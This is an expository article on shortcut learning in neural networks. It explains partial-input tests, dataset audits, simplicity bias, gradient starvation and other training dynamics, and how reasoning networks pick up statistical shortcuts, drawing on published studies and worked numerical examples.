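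Selection can also make a test too much like the training set, as in a study of optimisation algorithms, which search for the input that gives a mathematical function its lowest value. No single algorithm is best for every function, so engineers train models to predict which will do better. In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) trained a neural network to predict how often one algorithm, BIPOP CMA-ES, would beat another, Adaptive Nelder–Mead. They trained it on 100 variants of each of 24 standard functions and tested it on another 10 variants of each. The network received 59 numbers summarising each variant.

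Both algorithms compare a function's values only by order, not by how much they differ. Tanaka and colleagues could therefore stretch the scale of values unevenly without changing the order. The algorithms performed exactly as before on all 240 test variants, so a model that relied only on information the algorithms use would have made the same predictions as before.

Tanaka and colleagues found that the network's R² fell from 0.85 to 0.23 after the stretching. R² is the share of the variation in the results that the predictions explain, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Stretching leaves 36 of the 59 summary numbers unchanged, and a network given only those 36 scored 0.45 both before and after. The full network also had those 36 numbers, but it relied on others that the stretching changed.

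A likely reason is that the training and test variants came from the same 24 functions. A network that recognises the function can recall which algorithm usually wins on it, and the spacing of the values helps to identify the function. Tanaka and colleagues also removed the spacing from the input by computing all the summary numbers from ranks. R² on the original test fell from 0.85 to 0.66, but it stayed at 0.66 after stretching. An engineer who looked only at the original test would have rejected this more robust version. When the researchers left whole functions out of training, R² on those functions was negative in every condition, so neither version worked on new kinds of function.

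### The partial-input test

The hypothesis-only classifier is an example of a partial-input test. The tester withholds a part of the input that any intended solution must use, such as the premise or the X-ray, then either trains a new model on what remains or gives the reduced input to an existing model. Training a new model shows how well the remaining input predicts the answers in the dataset, while testing an existing model shows how well that model can answer without the missing part.

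The tester then compares the model's score on the partial input with its score on the full input and with chance. If the score is near chance, the model found little it could use in the remaining input. If it is near the full-input score, the benchmark barely tests whether the model can use the missing part. Testers can also remove different parts in turn to locate a clue. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) compares four conditions for questions about images: the full input, the input without the question, the input without the image, and the answer options alone.

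In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran such tests on six models, using illustrated multiple-choice questions from the medical journals *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, kept most of its score without the images.

| Questions | GPT-5 with images | GPT-5 without images |
|---|---|---|
| *JAMA* | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| NEJM | 80.9% | 67.6% |
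| 175 NEJM questions that need the image | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| The same 175, options in a new order | 70.9% | 32.0% |
| The same 175, all wrong options replaced | 90.9% | 20.0% |

The first two rows are weak evidence of a shortcut, because a model can legitimately use a written description of a patient's symptoms to make a diagnosis. Gu and colleagues therefore chose 175 questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image, many as short as "What is the diagnosis?". Guessing among five options would give 20%, so GPT-5 scored 46 points above chance with the image and still 18 points above chance without it.

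The last row helps to explain how. The researchers replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. This made the questions easier with the image, but without the image GPT-5's accuracy fell to chance. If the model had memorised the right answer to each question, it should still have picked that answer. Its guesses apparently depended on which wrong answers accompanied the right one.

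Testers who replace a model's real input should compare its score both with chance and with the score from always giving the most common answer. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), researchers replaced every X-ray with the same image of random noise or the same photograph of a cat. Several models then answered "no" whenever they answered a question about whether an abnormality was present. They kept 25% to 41% of their correct answers, but only because the right answer to those questions was "no". One medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, kept all its correct answers with both the noise and the cat, so it apparently made little use of the X-rays.

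The wording of the prompt also affects how well a model scores without images. In *MIRAGE* (2026), GPT-5.1 scored lower when the prompt said that the image was missing and asked for a guess than when it asked the question as if the image were there. Some models refuse to answer. GPT-4o scored 3.4% on the 175 medical questions without images, far below chance, because it often declined to answer. A low score can therefore reflect caution and does not prove that the question contains no clue.

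Other benchmarks depend much more on their images. On *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean test that covers many academic disciplines, Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 45.2% to 20.4% without the images, and GPT-5 Mini's fell from 21.3% to 9.8%. Some questions could still be answered from the text alone.

### Why a clue in the data need not be a clue in use

A partial-input test shows that a clue is available, but a model that sees the whole input may not rely on it. For example, when Bender and colleagues trained the photoacoustic networks on data in which scanner and disease were unrelated, the early layers still carried a good deal of information about the scanner. Yet the networks detected the disease about equally well on both scanners.

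Researchers can test whether a full model uses the clue by scoring it on examples where the clue fails. Gururangan and colleagues did this with three leading networks that saw both sentences, using only the SNLI examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong. The networks' accuracy fell from about 85% on the whole test set to about 70%. This suggests that the clues had helped, though these examples may also be harder for other reasons. But 70% is about twice chance, so the networks must have learned something beyond the clues the simple classifier found.

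Gu and colleagues tested more directly whether models use images. For 40 questions, they replaced the original image with one that made a wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They see the drop as a sign that models match images to familiar answers without really interpreting the images, though they concede that some of the new images may be harder to read. The result is also evidence that GPT-5 used the images. A model that ignored them would have repeated its old answers and scored at most 16.7%, because 83.3% of those answers were now wrong.

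A partial-input test can also miss a shortcut. Removing a photograph of a skin lesion removes the surgical ink with it, so the test cannot show whether the model uses the ink. It cannot detect a clue that depends on both parts of the input either. For example, a classifier given only one of the sentences cannot use the shared-words shortcut that McCoy and colleagues tested, so a hypothesis-only score at chance would not have ruled out that shortcut.

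### Searching a dataset before training

Drenkow and colleagues developed G-AUDIT, a tool that looks for possible shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic model. It scores each recorded attribute, such as a patient's age or the year of an image, on utility and detectability. *Data AUDIT* (2023), a forerunner of the tool, defines utility as the amount of information the attribute gives about the right answer. Detectability is how well a model can infer the attribute from the image or text. Utility corresponds roughly to a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the answer), and detectability to its availability (how easily a network can extract it). An attribute that scores high on both is a good candidate for a shortcut.

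The team applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a dataset of 25,331 skin lesion images used to train models to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. The audit ranked year of collection, image height and image width as the greatest risks. Their utility was about 0.05, compared with 0.035 for age and 0.003 for sex, and their detectability was between 0.86 and 0.89. Skin colour was moderately detectable, at 0.42, but had a utility of zero in this dataset.

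An image's height and width should be unrelated to cancer, but they can indicate which camera or clinic produced the image. The researchers resized every image to the same dimensions, yet the original dimensions were still detectable. Using an artificial attribute whose usefulness they could adjust, they estimated that a model relying on a shortcut as informative as the original dimensions could lose about 0.2 in AUROC in the worst case. This is a rough upper limit, because a model might not use the attribute at all.

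G-AUDIT can only assess recorded attributes. The team did not test rulers or surgical ink as attributes in the skin image collection, so the audit could have detected them only indirectly, through an attribute such as image size that indicates which clinic an image came from.

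## Why training settles on the shortcut

An audit can show that a shortcut is available, but not why a network learned it. In the stars and moons example, shape, location and pixel count fitted the labels equally well, so the labels alone cannot explain why the network learned to use location. Researchers use the term inductive bias for everything besides the labels that makes training more likely to produce some solutions than others. It depends on the network's architecture, how features appear in the input data, the loss function, and the optimiser, which is the procedure that adjusts the weights.

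### A preference for the simplest feature

Training tends to find simple rules first and often stops there. This is called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature alone. Fewer pieces mean a simpler feature. If all positive examples have high values of the feature and all negative examples have low ones, a single cut-off is enough. If the two classes alternate in five bands along the feature's range, the boundary needs four cut-offs, so the feature is more complex.

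The researchers then built datasets in which every feature predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a trained network used, they scrambled some of them by shuffling their values among the examples, which broke the link with the label. One network had a single simple feature and 249 complex ones to choose from. When they scrambled all 249 complex features, its AUC stayed at 1.0. When they scrambled only the simple one, its AUC fell to 0.5, which is chance. (AUC here is the area under the precision-recall curve, a different ranking score from the AUROC used for the medical scans, but also 1.0 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing when the classes are equally common.)

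Networks could learn the complex features, and reached 100% accuracy with them when Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature from similar datasets. The researchers found the same pattern with images. They joined each handwritten digit to a photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image-recognition networks used only the digit, although a network trained on the photographs alone got 95.4% right.

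Ignoring the photographs did not lower these networks' in-distribution accuracy, because the digit always predicted the label correctly. In another experiment, the simple feature predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time, while each complex feature always did. All six networks that Shah and colleagues trained still relied on the simple feature alone and scored about 95% on in-distribution tests. Simplicity bias can therefore lower in-distribution accuracy too. However, these datasets were artificial, and the researchers only conjecture that the same happens widely in real data.

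Some of this behaviour follows from theory. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) studied data whose features are independent of one another within each class, and where only one feature separates the classes with a single cut-off. They proved that, under some technical conditions, an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer ends up relying on that feature alone, however many other features are predictive. They also found that networks trained on two real image datasets depended on only a few directions in the input, even though a second network could classify well using the rest of the input.

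One possible reason training settles on a shortcut is that simple rules are easier to find. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* reports that networks trained on data with several equally predictive cues tended to rely on simple ones, such as colour and, in photographs of faces, ethnicity. Far more settings of the weights produced these solutions than produced the others. The simple solutions also tended to lie in flatter regions, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Training that starts from random weights is more likely to end in a large region than in a small one.

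### Predictivity and availability

How easily a network can use a feature depends on more than the number of cut-offs. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. An ideal statistical classifier would ignore availability, but it should still make some use of a shortcut that adds information. The researchers therefore define shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the ideal classifier's reliance on it.

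Researchers generated data from two hidden quantities, an intended feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that was right at most 90% of the time. To make the shortcut more available, they multiplied it by a larger number before mixing it into the input. When the two features were equally predictive, networks preferred the more available one. With enough amplification, they preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive. For example, networks showed a clear shortcut bias when the shortcut was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong as the intended feature.

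The bias also depended on architecture. It was larger in deeper networks and in networks with nonlinear units. The most common nonlinear unit is the ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative values into zero. A single hidden layer of ReLUs was enough to produce the bias, whereas linear networks were relatively unbiased.

In images, a feature can become more available by covering more pixels. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square, with each shape's colour serving as one feature. When the circle had four times the square's area, ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, relied too heavily on the circle's colour, even if it was less predictive. They also tested networks on Waterbirds, a dataset in which waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land. The networks relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. Enlarging the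 bird, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour made them more accurate on birds against unusual backgrounds. Availability may also contribute to image networks' preference for texture over shape.

The paper's theoretical analysis uses the neural tangent kernel, a standard approximation of how a very wide network trains. Under this approximation, a ReLU network with one hidden layer is biased towards more available features, but a linear network is not. The ReLU network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ rises with its predictivity. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ ≈ 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ ≈ 1.04. The network therefore becomes more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature's amplification is more than about 1.24 times the other's.

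The theorem is more informative about the direction of the bias than about its size. Hermann and colleagues measured sensitivity by taking successive derivatives with respect to each feature's amplification, and the derivatives for the two features differ only from the ninth onwards. The proof also assumes that the examples in each class lie close together, which matters for the linear result.

### One step of gradient descent

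A linear model can still have a strong early preference for the more available feature. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, shows this in a single training step. The model has one weight for each feature and produces the output

f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The label y is +1 or −1, and the loss on each example is log(1 + e^(−yf)). The shortcut feature x₁ is +3 or −3 and has the same sign as y in 90% of examples. The intended feature x₂ always equals y.

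Both weights start at zero, so the output is zero for every example. Differentiating the loss shows that the first step sets each weight to half the learning rate times the average of y multiplied by the feature. That average is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 2.4 for the shortcut and 1 for the intended feature, so after one step the shortcut's weight is 2.4 times as large.

A feature's contribution to the output is its weight times its value. When the shortcut points to the correct answer, it adds 2.4 × 3 = 7.2 units towards that answer, and the intended feature adds 1 × 1 = 1. When the shortcut points to the wrong answer, the total is −7.2 + 1 = −6.2, so the model answers wrongly. After one step, the model gets 90% of examples right and makes exactly the same mistakes as a rule that uses only the shortcut. The shortcut's size increases both its weight's growth and that weight's effect on the output.

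This calculation describes only early training. If the model has no other inputs, further training corrects the mistakes. Raising the shortcut's weight helps most examples but hurts the rest, while raising the intended feature's weight helps all of them. Late in training, the opposing effects on the shortcut's weight balance when 0.9e^(−s) = 0.1e^(s), where s is the size of the shortcut's contribution to the output, so s = ln 3, or about 1.1. The intended feature's contribution keeps growing past that level, so the model eventually gets every example right.

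This therefore does not conflict with the finding that linear networks are relatively unbiased. Hermann and colleagues' theory describes networks after training has finished, and the inputs in their main experiments were built only from the two features.

### How fitted examples stop contributing

In practice, the intended feature may never catch up, because training pays less and less attention to examples that the network already gets right. Call yf the margin, m. It is positive when the answer is correct and grows as the output moves further to the correct side. Each example's contribution to the gradient includes the factor

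1 / (1 + e^m)

This factor is 0.5 at the start of training, when the margin is zero. At a margin of 5 it is 0.0067, about 75 times smaller, whichever feature produced the margin. Once a network has used grass to classify the photographs of cows in meadows, those photographs contribute very little to learning the shape of a cow, even though they all show it.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for a related effect, in which the most frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, defined the effect formally. One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in a simplified wide network with two interacting features of unequal strength. The network trains on cross-entropy,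 the usual classification loss, whose two-class form is the logistic loss above.

In their illustration, a network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two crescents of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and vertical coordinates. The researchers then moved the points slightly so a straight line could just fit between the classes. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Training for longer, changing the optimiser or adding common safeguards against overfitting did not bring back the curve. A penalty on large outputs restored it by stopping the network from lowering its loss by pushing one feature's contribution ever higher.

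### Why the exceptions may not force a correction

Gradient starvation explains why the majority stops contributing to the gradient, but the examples on which the shortcut fails still have a high loss. In the two-feature example, they eventually make the network learn the intended feature. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows how a network can instead fit such examples without learning that feature.

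The data had the same form as the worked example, with a shortcut of size 10 that was right 90% of the time and an intended feature of size 1 that was always right, plus 298 inputs of random noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly, with a loss of around one billionth. On new examples, it was right about 90% of the time when the shortcut was right, but only about 30% of the time when the shortcut was wrong. It therefore scored below 40% on test data in which the shortcut was right only 10% of the time. With the training mix of nine to one, its accuracy would be about 84%, so an in-distribution test would have revealed that the model had not fully learned the intended rule.

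The model used the noise to memorise the exceptions. Each example has its own random pattern of noise, and with enough noise inputs these patterns barely overlap. The model can therefore give some weight to the exceptions' patterns without much effect on its predictions for the other examples.

Cross-entropy training favours this solution because the shortcut can achieve the same margin with a smaller weight. When a linear model can classify all its training data correctly, long training leads it towards the rule that gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible weights. The intended feature needs a weight of 1 to achieve that margin, but a shortcut ten times as large needs only 0.1. Puli and colleagues proved that the trained model depends more on the shortcut than on the intended feature if the exceptions are few enough, the noise inputs numerous enough and the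 shortcut large enough. This can happen even when there are more examples than weights, so an oversized model is not the only possible cause.

Linear models can be biased towards the shortcut after training if the data contain incidental details to memorise, as photographs and sentences do in abundance. Puli and colleagues also proved that, in their linear set-up with more examples than input dimensions, a model that gives every example the same margin must use only the intended feature. They designed loss functions that discourage overly large margins, and these reduced shortcut learning in several image and language tasks.

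### Learning speed and lasting influence

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) argues that margins are not the only cause of shortcut learning. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. It can be split into independent patterns of output across the data, called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue λ that sets how fast the network learns it. With a squared-error loss, the remaining error on a pattern is proportional to e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is time, so the network learns a pattern with ten times the eigenvalue ten times as fast.

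Lim and colleagues analysed linear networks on data that form clusters, where most examples belong to clusters that share the shortcut. The patterns associated with these large clusters have the largest eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut first. The large clusters can also keep more influence after training. If the centres of the clusters lie at right angles to one another, the final weight on a cluster's direction has the size

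w = πr / (v + πr²)

where π is the share of examples in the cluster, r is the distance of its centre from zero, and v is the average spread of the examples around their centres. With r = 1 and v = 0.2, a cluster that contains 45% of the examples gets a weight of 0.69, while one that contains 5% gets 0.20. If there is no spread, both get a weight of 1.

This helps explain the earlier linear result, since Hermann and colleagues assumed in their proof that the spread was small. It also limits what controlling the margins can achieve. Lim and colleagues proved that a very strong penalty on large outputs leads a linear network to the same decision boundary as squared-error training, which can still favour the large clusters. The theorem on equal margins applies to data in which the intended feature has exactly the same size in every example. When examples are spread out, a linear rule generally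 cannot give them all the same margin.

To test the theory on a realistic network, Lim and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where the task is to recognise blond hair. On both datasets, the shortcut labels matched the fast-learning patterns better than the true labels did. This supports the theory, but the evidence is not fully independent, because the researchers had identified the shortcut labels from the trained network's predictions.

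### The effect of random batches

The optimiser may also influence which feature the network learns. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) models training as a game in which each example is a player with two strategies. An example can push the weights mainly towards a part of the network that detects the intended feature or towards a part that detects the shortcut. Its payoff is the fall in its loss after a training step. Strategies with higher payoffs become more common, and a few players switch strategies at random.

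If the network has already learned much of the shortcut, the intended strategy may work best when every example follows it, while the shortcut strategy is safer when examples are split between the two. Li, Gai and Zhang proved that, under their assumptions, the shortcut strategy takes over when each training step uses the whole training set, and the intended strategy takes over when each step uses a small random batch. A random batch sometimes contains many examples that follow the intended strategy, and these can reinforce one another.

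One experiment trained networks to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in coloured images. Colour matched the right answer 90% of the time. It also accounted for about 25% of the variation in the images, compared with 17% for the two groups of digits, so colour was the more available feature. Training on the whole set at once and training in batches of 128 both reached 100% accuracy on the training set. The gradients of individual examples then grouped mainly by colour in the network trained on the whole set, and mainly by digit group in the one trained in batches. Adding random noise to the images increased the shortcut bias, which is expected if networks use noise to memorise exceptions to the colour rule.

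In-distribution accuracy was 97.10% when each update used the whole training set and 98.06% when it used a small batch, a difference too small to be much evidence about shortcuts. The theory also assumes that separate parts of the network handle the two features, which Li, Gai and Zhang checked only in a small network. Engineers already use small batches for almost all training and still get networks that rely on shortcuts, so small batches are clearly not a complete remedy.

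### Classifiers that must model the whole input

If networks settle on shortcuts because shortcuts remove the gradient for other features, then a loss that stays high when the network learns only the shortcut should weaken the bias towards shortcuts. One way to test this is with generative classifiers. An ordinary classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of a label given an input. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), the probability of an input given a label, and then chooses the label with the highest p(x|y)p(y). Recognising water may be enough to guess the label "waterbird", but modelling a whole photograph of a waterbird requires learning more than the water.

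In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) compared the two approaches on five datasets. For images, they used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a picture, and chose the label that most helped the model do this. For text, they used a language model and chose the label under which the text was most probable. They trained all the models from scratch. The shifted tests in the table measure accuracy on the group of examples where the model does worst, such as waterbirds on land, or on data from a new source.

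| Dataset and shifted test | In distribution: ordinary | In distribution: generative | Shifted: ordinary | Shifted: generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA hair colour, worst group | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon tissue slides, new hospital | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW satellite images, worst region in a later period | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
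| CivilComments online comments, worst group | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did better on all five shifted tests and also beat three methods designed to counter shortcuts. On images, they had a different architecture from the other classifiers and were much larger. Size is an unlikely explanation, though, because larger ordinary networks did no better on Waterbirds.

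The comparison on CivilComments was cleaner because Li, Kumar and Pathak could use the same architecture for both approaches. Accuracy on the worst group was 35.7% with ordinary training and 61.4% with generative training. Training the ordinary classifier to predict the text as well, but without giving it the label, left this accuracy at 35.4%. As the starvation account predicts, the gradient from majority examples soon almost disappeared in the ordinary classifier, whereas it rose slightly during training in the generative classifier.

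But on CivilComments, generative training gave in-distribution accuracy about 11 points lower than ordinary training did. A generative classifier also has to score the input under every possible label, which makes diffusion models impractically slow for most uses. The method doesn't always favour the intended feature, either. In a simulation, Li, Kumar and Pathak compared a simple generative classifier with logistic regression. The generative classifier ignored the shortcut when the intended feature varied little within each class. When they made the intended feature four times as variable, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression both in and out of distribution. It seems to rely on features that vary little within each class, which helps only if the intended feature is one of them.

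### Networks trained to differ

Another approach is to keep ordinary training but look for several different solutions. Changing the random seed is not always enough to find them. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, made collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph of an object. During training, any one of the four was enough to determine the label. They trained 32 networks with different seeds, tested each on collages where only one picture was informative, and repeated the experiment five times. Every network used the handwritten digit and scored about 50%, or chance, on each of the other pictures.

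The random seed mattered much more for BERT and for the networks trained on brackets, probably because the competing rules there were closer in how easy they were to use, so small random differences could decide which one a network learned. In the collages, the digit was so much easier to use that the networks always relied on it. Penalizing large outputs, which had worked for the crescents, did not help with the collages either.

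Teney and colleagues next trained the 32 networks together, penalizing any two that responded the same way to small changes in the input. The best network for each picture now scored 96% on handwritten digits, 82% on house numbers, 69% on clothing and 61% on objects. Networks trained with only one informative picture, and so with no easier feature to use instead, scored 99.7%, 90%, 77% and 69%. The neglected features were therefore learnable, at least in large part.

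The gains were smaller on more realistic images. On a task that involved recognising activities such as climbing in unfamiliar places, the best of 64 networks improved from 64.9% to 67.1%. Getting that gain also depends on identifying the best network, which Teney and colleagues did using results on the shifted test. Nothing in the training set indicates whether the task is to recognise the activity or the place, so choosing the best network requires outside information, such as a few examples from a new setting or an expert's knowledge of which part of the image should matter.

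### When the simplest rule is the right one

Simplicity bias is also one of the leading explanations for why neural networks generalise. As Shah and colleagues note, networks are flexible enough to fit even randomly assigned labels. A preference for simple rules steers training away from memorising the examples.

Gradient starvation can help in the same way. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that starving the weaker features can prevent overfitting if the dominant feature is equally reliable in the training and test data. For example, ignoring faint patterns in the background noise of an X-ray helps a network if those patterns occur only by chance in the training set, but does harm if the faint pattern is an early sign of disease and the dominant feature is a hospital's label.

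No inductive bias can be best for every task, and simplicity bias helps when the intended rule is simpler than the other rules that fit the training data. Teney and colleagues expect the intended rule to be the simplest less often as engineers apply neural networks to harder problems. The more complex the intended rule, the more likely a dataset is to contain a simpler incidental pattern.

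## Shortcuts in multi-step reasoning

In a multi-step reasoning task, the intended rule is a procedure, such as working through a chain of deductions one at a time. The procedure may take a dozen steps, while estimating the answer from a rough statistic of the whole problem takes only one, so a network has an easier alternative to learn. Researchers can generate these problems by computer, so they know the correct procedure exactly and can build test problems on which a suspected shortcut fails.

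### Following a chain or counting minus signs

Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, trained networks on lists of small equations such as

a=+1; b=−a; c=b; d=−c

The network has to give each letter's value, which is always 1 or −1. The intended procedure starts with a = 1 and follows the chain to get b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1. The main experiments used lists of 12 equations in scrambled order, so the network also had to work out which equation came next.

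Counting the minus signs is an easier way to get the value of the last letter, which is the only letter that appears just once. Each minus sign in the list flips the value once on the way to the last letter, so that letter is 1 if the number of minus signs is even and −1 if it is odd. The list above has two, so d is 1. Counting always gives the right value for the last letter when the list forms a single chain. It fails on "a=+1; b=−a; c=−a", where b and c both depend directly on a. This list also has two minus signs, so counting gives 1 for c, but the right value is −1.

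The researchers trained BERT and ALBERT, a relative of BERT that reuses the same weights in every layer, from random weights. Both became accurate on new 12-equation lists. During training, accuracy on the last letter rose before accuracy on almost all the others, whereas a network that followed the chain should learn the last letter last. As it rose, accuracy on a letter the network had already learned fell. Later, accuracy on the last letter dropped and then improved together with the rest. Zhang, Backurs and colleagues infer that the networks first counted minus signs and then replaced counting with a rule that could produce all 12 values. This fits the learning curves well, though the curves do not show the counting directly.

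Training discouraged counting, because the labels included 11 letters for which it does not work. In another experiment, the researchers trained some networks on the right answers for only the first five letters and others on those for the first five and the last, then tested them on all 12. The networks that had also trained on the last letter did worse on the sixth letter for BERT and the seventh for ALBERT. They had more information, but the additional answers made the shortcut available.

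Pretraining changed the order of learning. When training started from the published versions of BERT and ALBERT, which had already been trained on ordinary text, accuracy on the last letter improved at the same time as on the others or later. The likely reason is that some of pretrained BERT's attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that move information between positions in the input, already linked repeated occurrences of the same word, while others linked neighbouring words. Following the chain requires both operations, the first to find the next equation that mentions b and the second to carry the value across the equals sign. Familiarity with the symbols was not the reason, since replacing "=" and "−" with arbitrary symbols made no difference to pretrained BERT.

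To test this, the researchers trained two heads in each layer of randomly initialized networks to perform these operations on meaningless sequences. These networks also seemed to avoid the shortcut. Pretraining therefore seems to have helped by making the intended procedure quicker to learn. By the time a randomly initialized network had learned to count, pretrained BERT could already solve the whole chain.

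Architecture also affected accuracy on letters beyond those used in training. After training on only the first six letters, ALBERT was almost perfect on the next two, while BERT, starting from random weights, did only slightly better than chance on the next one. Following a chain requires repeating one operation, and ALBERT's layers all apply the same operation because they share weights.

### Logic problems drawn in two ways

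In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied logic problems whose shortcuts are harder to identify than the counting rule. Each problem gives some facts ("Alice is smart"), some rules ("if smart and cautious, then sad") and a query ("Alice is sad"), and the network decides whether the query follows. The adjectives come from a list of 150, and their meanings are irrelevant. The intended procedure, forward chaining, starts with the facts, adds every conclusion whose conditions are all established, and repeats. The problems needed up to six rounds.

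The researchers generated problems in two ways. The rules-first method picks facts and rules at random and works out the answer. The answers-first method randomly marks each adjective as true or false and picks facts and rules that fit. Either method can produce any problem in the space, but with different probabilities. They trained BERT on several hundred thousand problems from each method and tested it on new problems from both. They also trained it on a mixture of the two and tested it on a third set, which they made by adjusting the answers-first method so that queries tended to have more alternative proofs.

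| Training problems | Test problems | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules-first | Answers-first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answers-first | Answers-first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answers-first | Rules-first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
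| Both | Adjusted answers-first | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

Forward chaining gives the right answer however the problem was generated, so a network that had learned it would have scored about the same in every row. Training on the mixture did not fix this, because a fairly small change to one of its two methods lowered accuracy on six-step problems to near chance. But the rules-first network transferred well on short problems, so it may have learned something close to the right procedure for proofs of one or two steps.

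The researchers traced part of the failure to what they call statistical features, simple measurements of a problem that correlate with its answer. One is the number of rules. Adding a rule can never make a provable query unprovable, so a query is more likely to be provable when there are more rules. In the rules-first data, the query was provable in about half of the problems with 38 rules and in 93% of those with 80. Other features include the number of facts and the average length of a rule, since rules with more conditions are harder to trigger. These correlations come from the logic of the problems, so they would be present even in data collected without mistakes.

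To check whether BERT used the number of rules, the researchers built a balanced dataset in which half of the queries were provable at each number of rules up to 80. The original rules-first network scored 88.3% on six-step problems from the balanced set, down from 95.5%. A network trained on the balanced data scored 94.4% on the balanced problems and 97.0% on the original rules-first problems. The balanced problems were therefore probably somewhat harder, but that explains only part of the original network's drop. The balanced network also scored 68.1% on six-step answers-first problems, compared with 57.3% for the original network. Removing one statistical feature helped, but most of the gap between rules-first and answers-first accuracy remained, presumably because of other features.

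Removing many features together quickly becomes expensive. Suppose a share p of the problems with some property have provable queries. To balance them, one keeps all the unprovable ones and an equal number of provable ones, which is 2(1 − p) of the total. The researchers therefore have to generate

k = 1 / (2(1 − p))

times as many problems as they want to keep. Among rules-first problems with 15 facts, 90.8% of the queries were provable, so k is about 5.5. Restricting these to a narrow range of average rule length raises p to 97.5% and k to 20. Fixing the number of rules at 58 as well raises them to 99.1% and about 56. The more features one combines, the better they predict the answer and the more data one has to discard.

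Zhang, Li and colleagues proved that BERT's architecture can implement the intended solution by writing suitable weights by hand. The first layer parses the text, and every later layer carries out one round of forward chaining. This hand-built model solved every problem of up to ten steps. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them when a combination of statistical features can already make the loss very low. The hand-built model also uses identical weights in all its reasoning layers. BERT, unlike ALBERT, has to learn each layer's weights separately, which may make that solution harder to learn.

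### Digit patterns withheld from training

Networks sometimes learn a procedure well enough to apply it to unseen cases. Zhang, Raghu and colleagues (2021), in *Pointer Value Retrieval*, gave networks a row of 11 digits. The first digit points to a position in the row. In the simplest version, the answer is the digit at that position. In harder versions, the network has to add up a window of neighbouring digits and give the last digit of the sum.

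A network could have memorised the answer for every combination of pointer and window. To rule this out, the researchers removed every training example whose window contained certain patterns, such as 0, 1, 2 in that order, and tested the networks only on those patterns. The networks still scored 100% in the hardest version, which withheld all six orderings of 0, 1 and 2. Copying the answer from a similar training example would not have worked, because changing any one digit in the window changes the sum.

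Training was often unstable with windows of four digits, and this result excludes runs with less than 60% accuracy on the training data. It therefore shows what networks can learn when training goes well, and Zhang, Raghu and colleagues call it a partial success.

The same paper reports a clear failure on a related task with images. Four handwritten digits form a square, and the top-left digit is the pointer. A pointer of 0 to 3 means the answer is the top-right digit, 4 to 6 means bottom left, and 7 to 9 means bottom right. During training, the digits 1 to 3 never appeared in the top right, and the researchers excluded other digits from the other two answer positions. The networks reached 100% accuracy on the training data. On test images that contained only the excluded placements, they did worse than random guessing.

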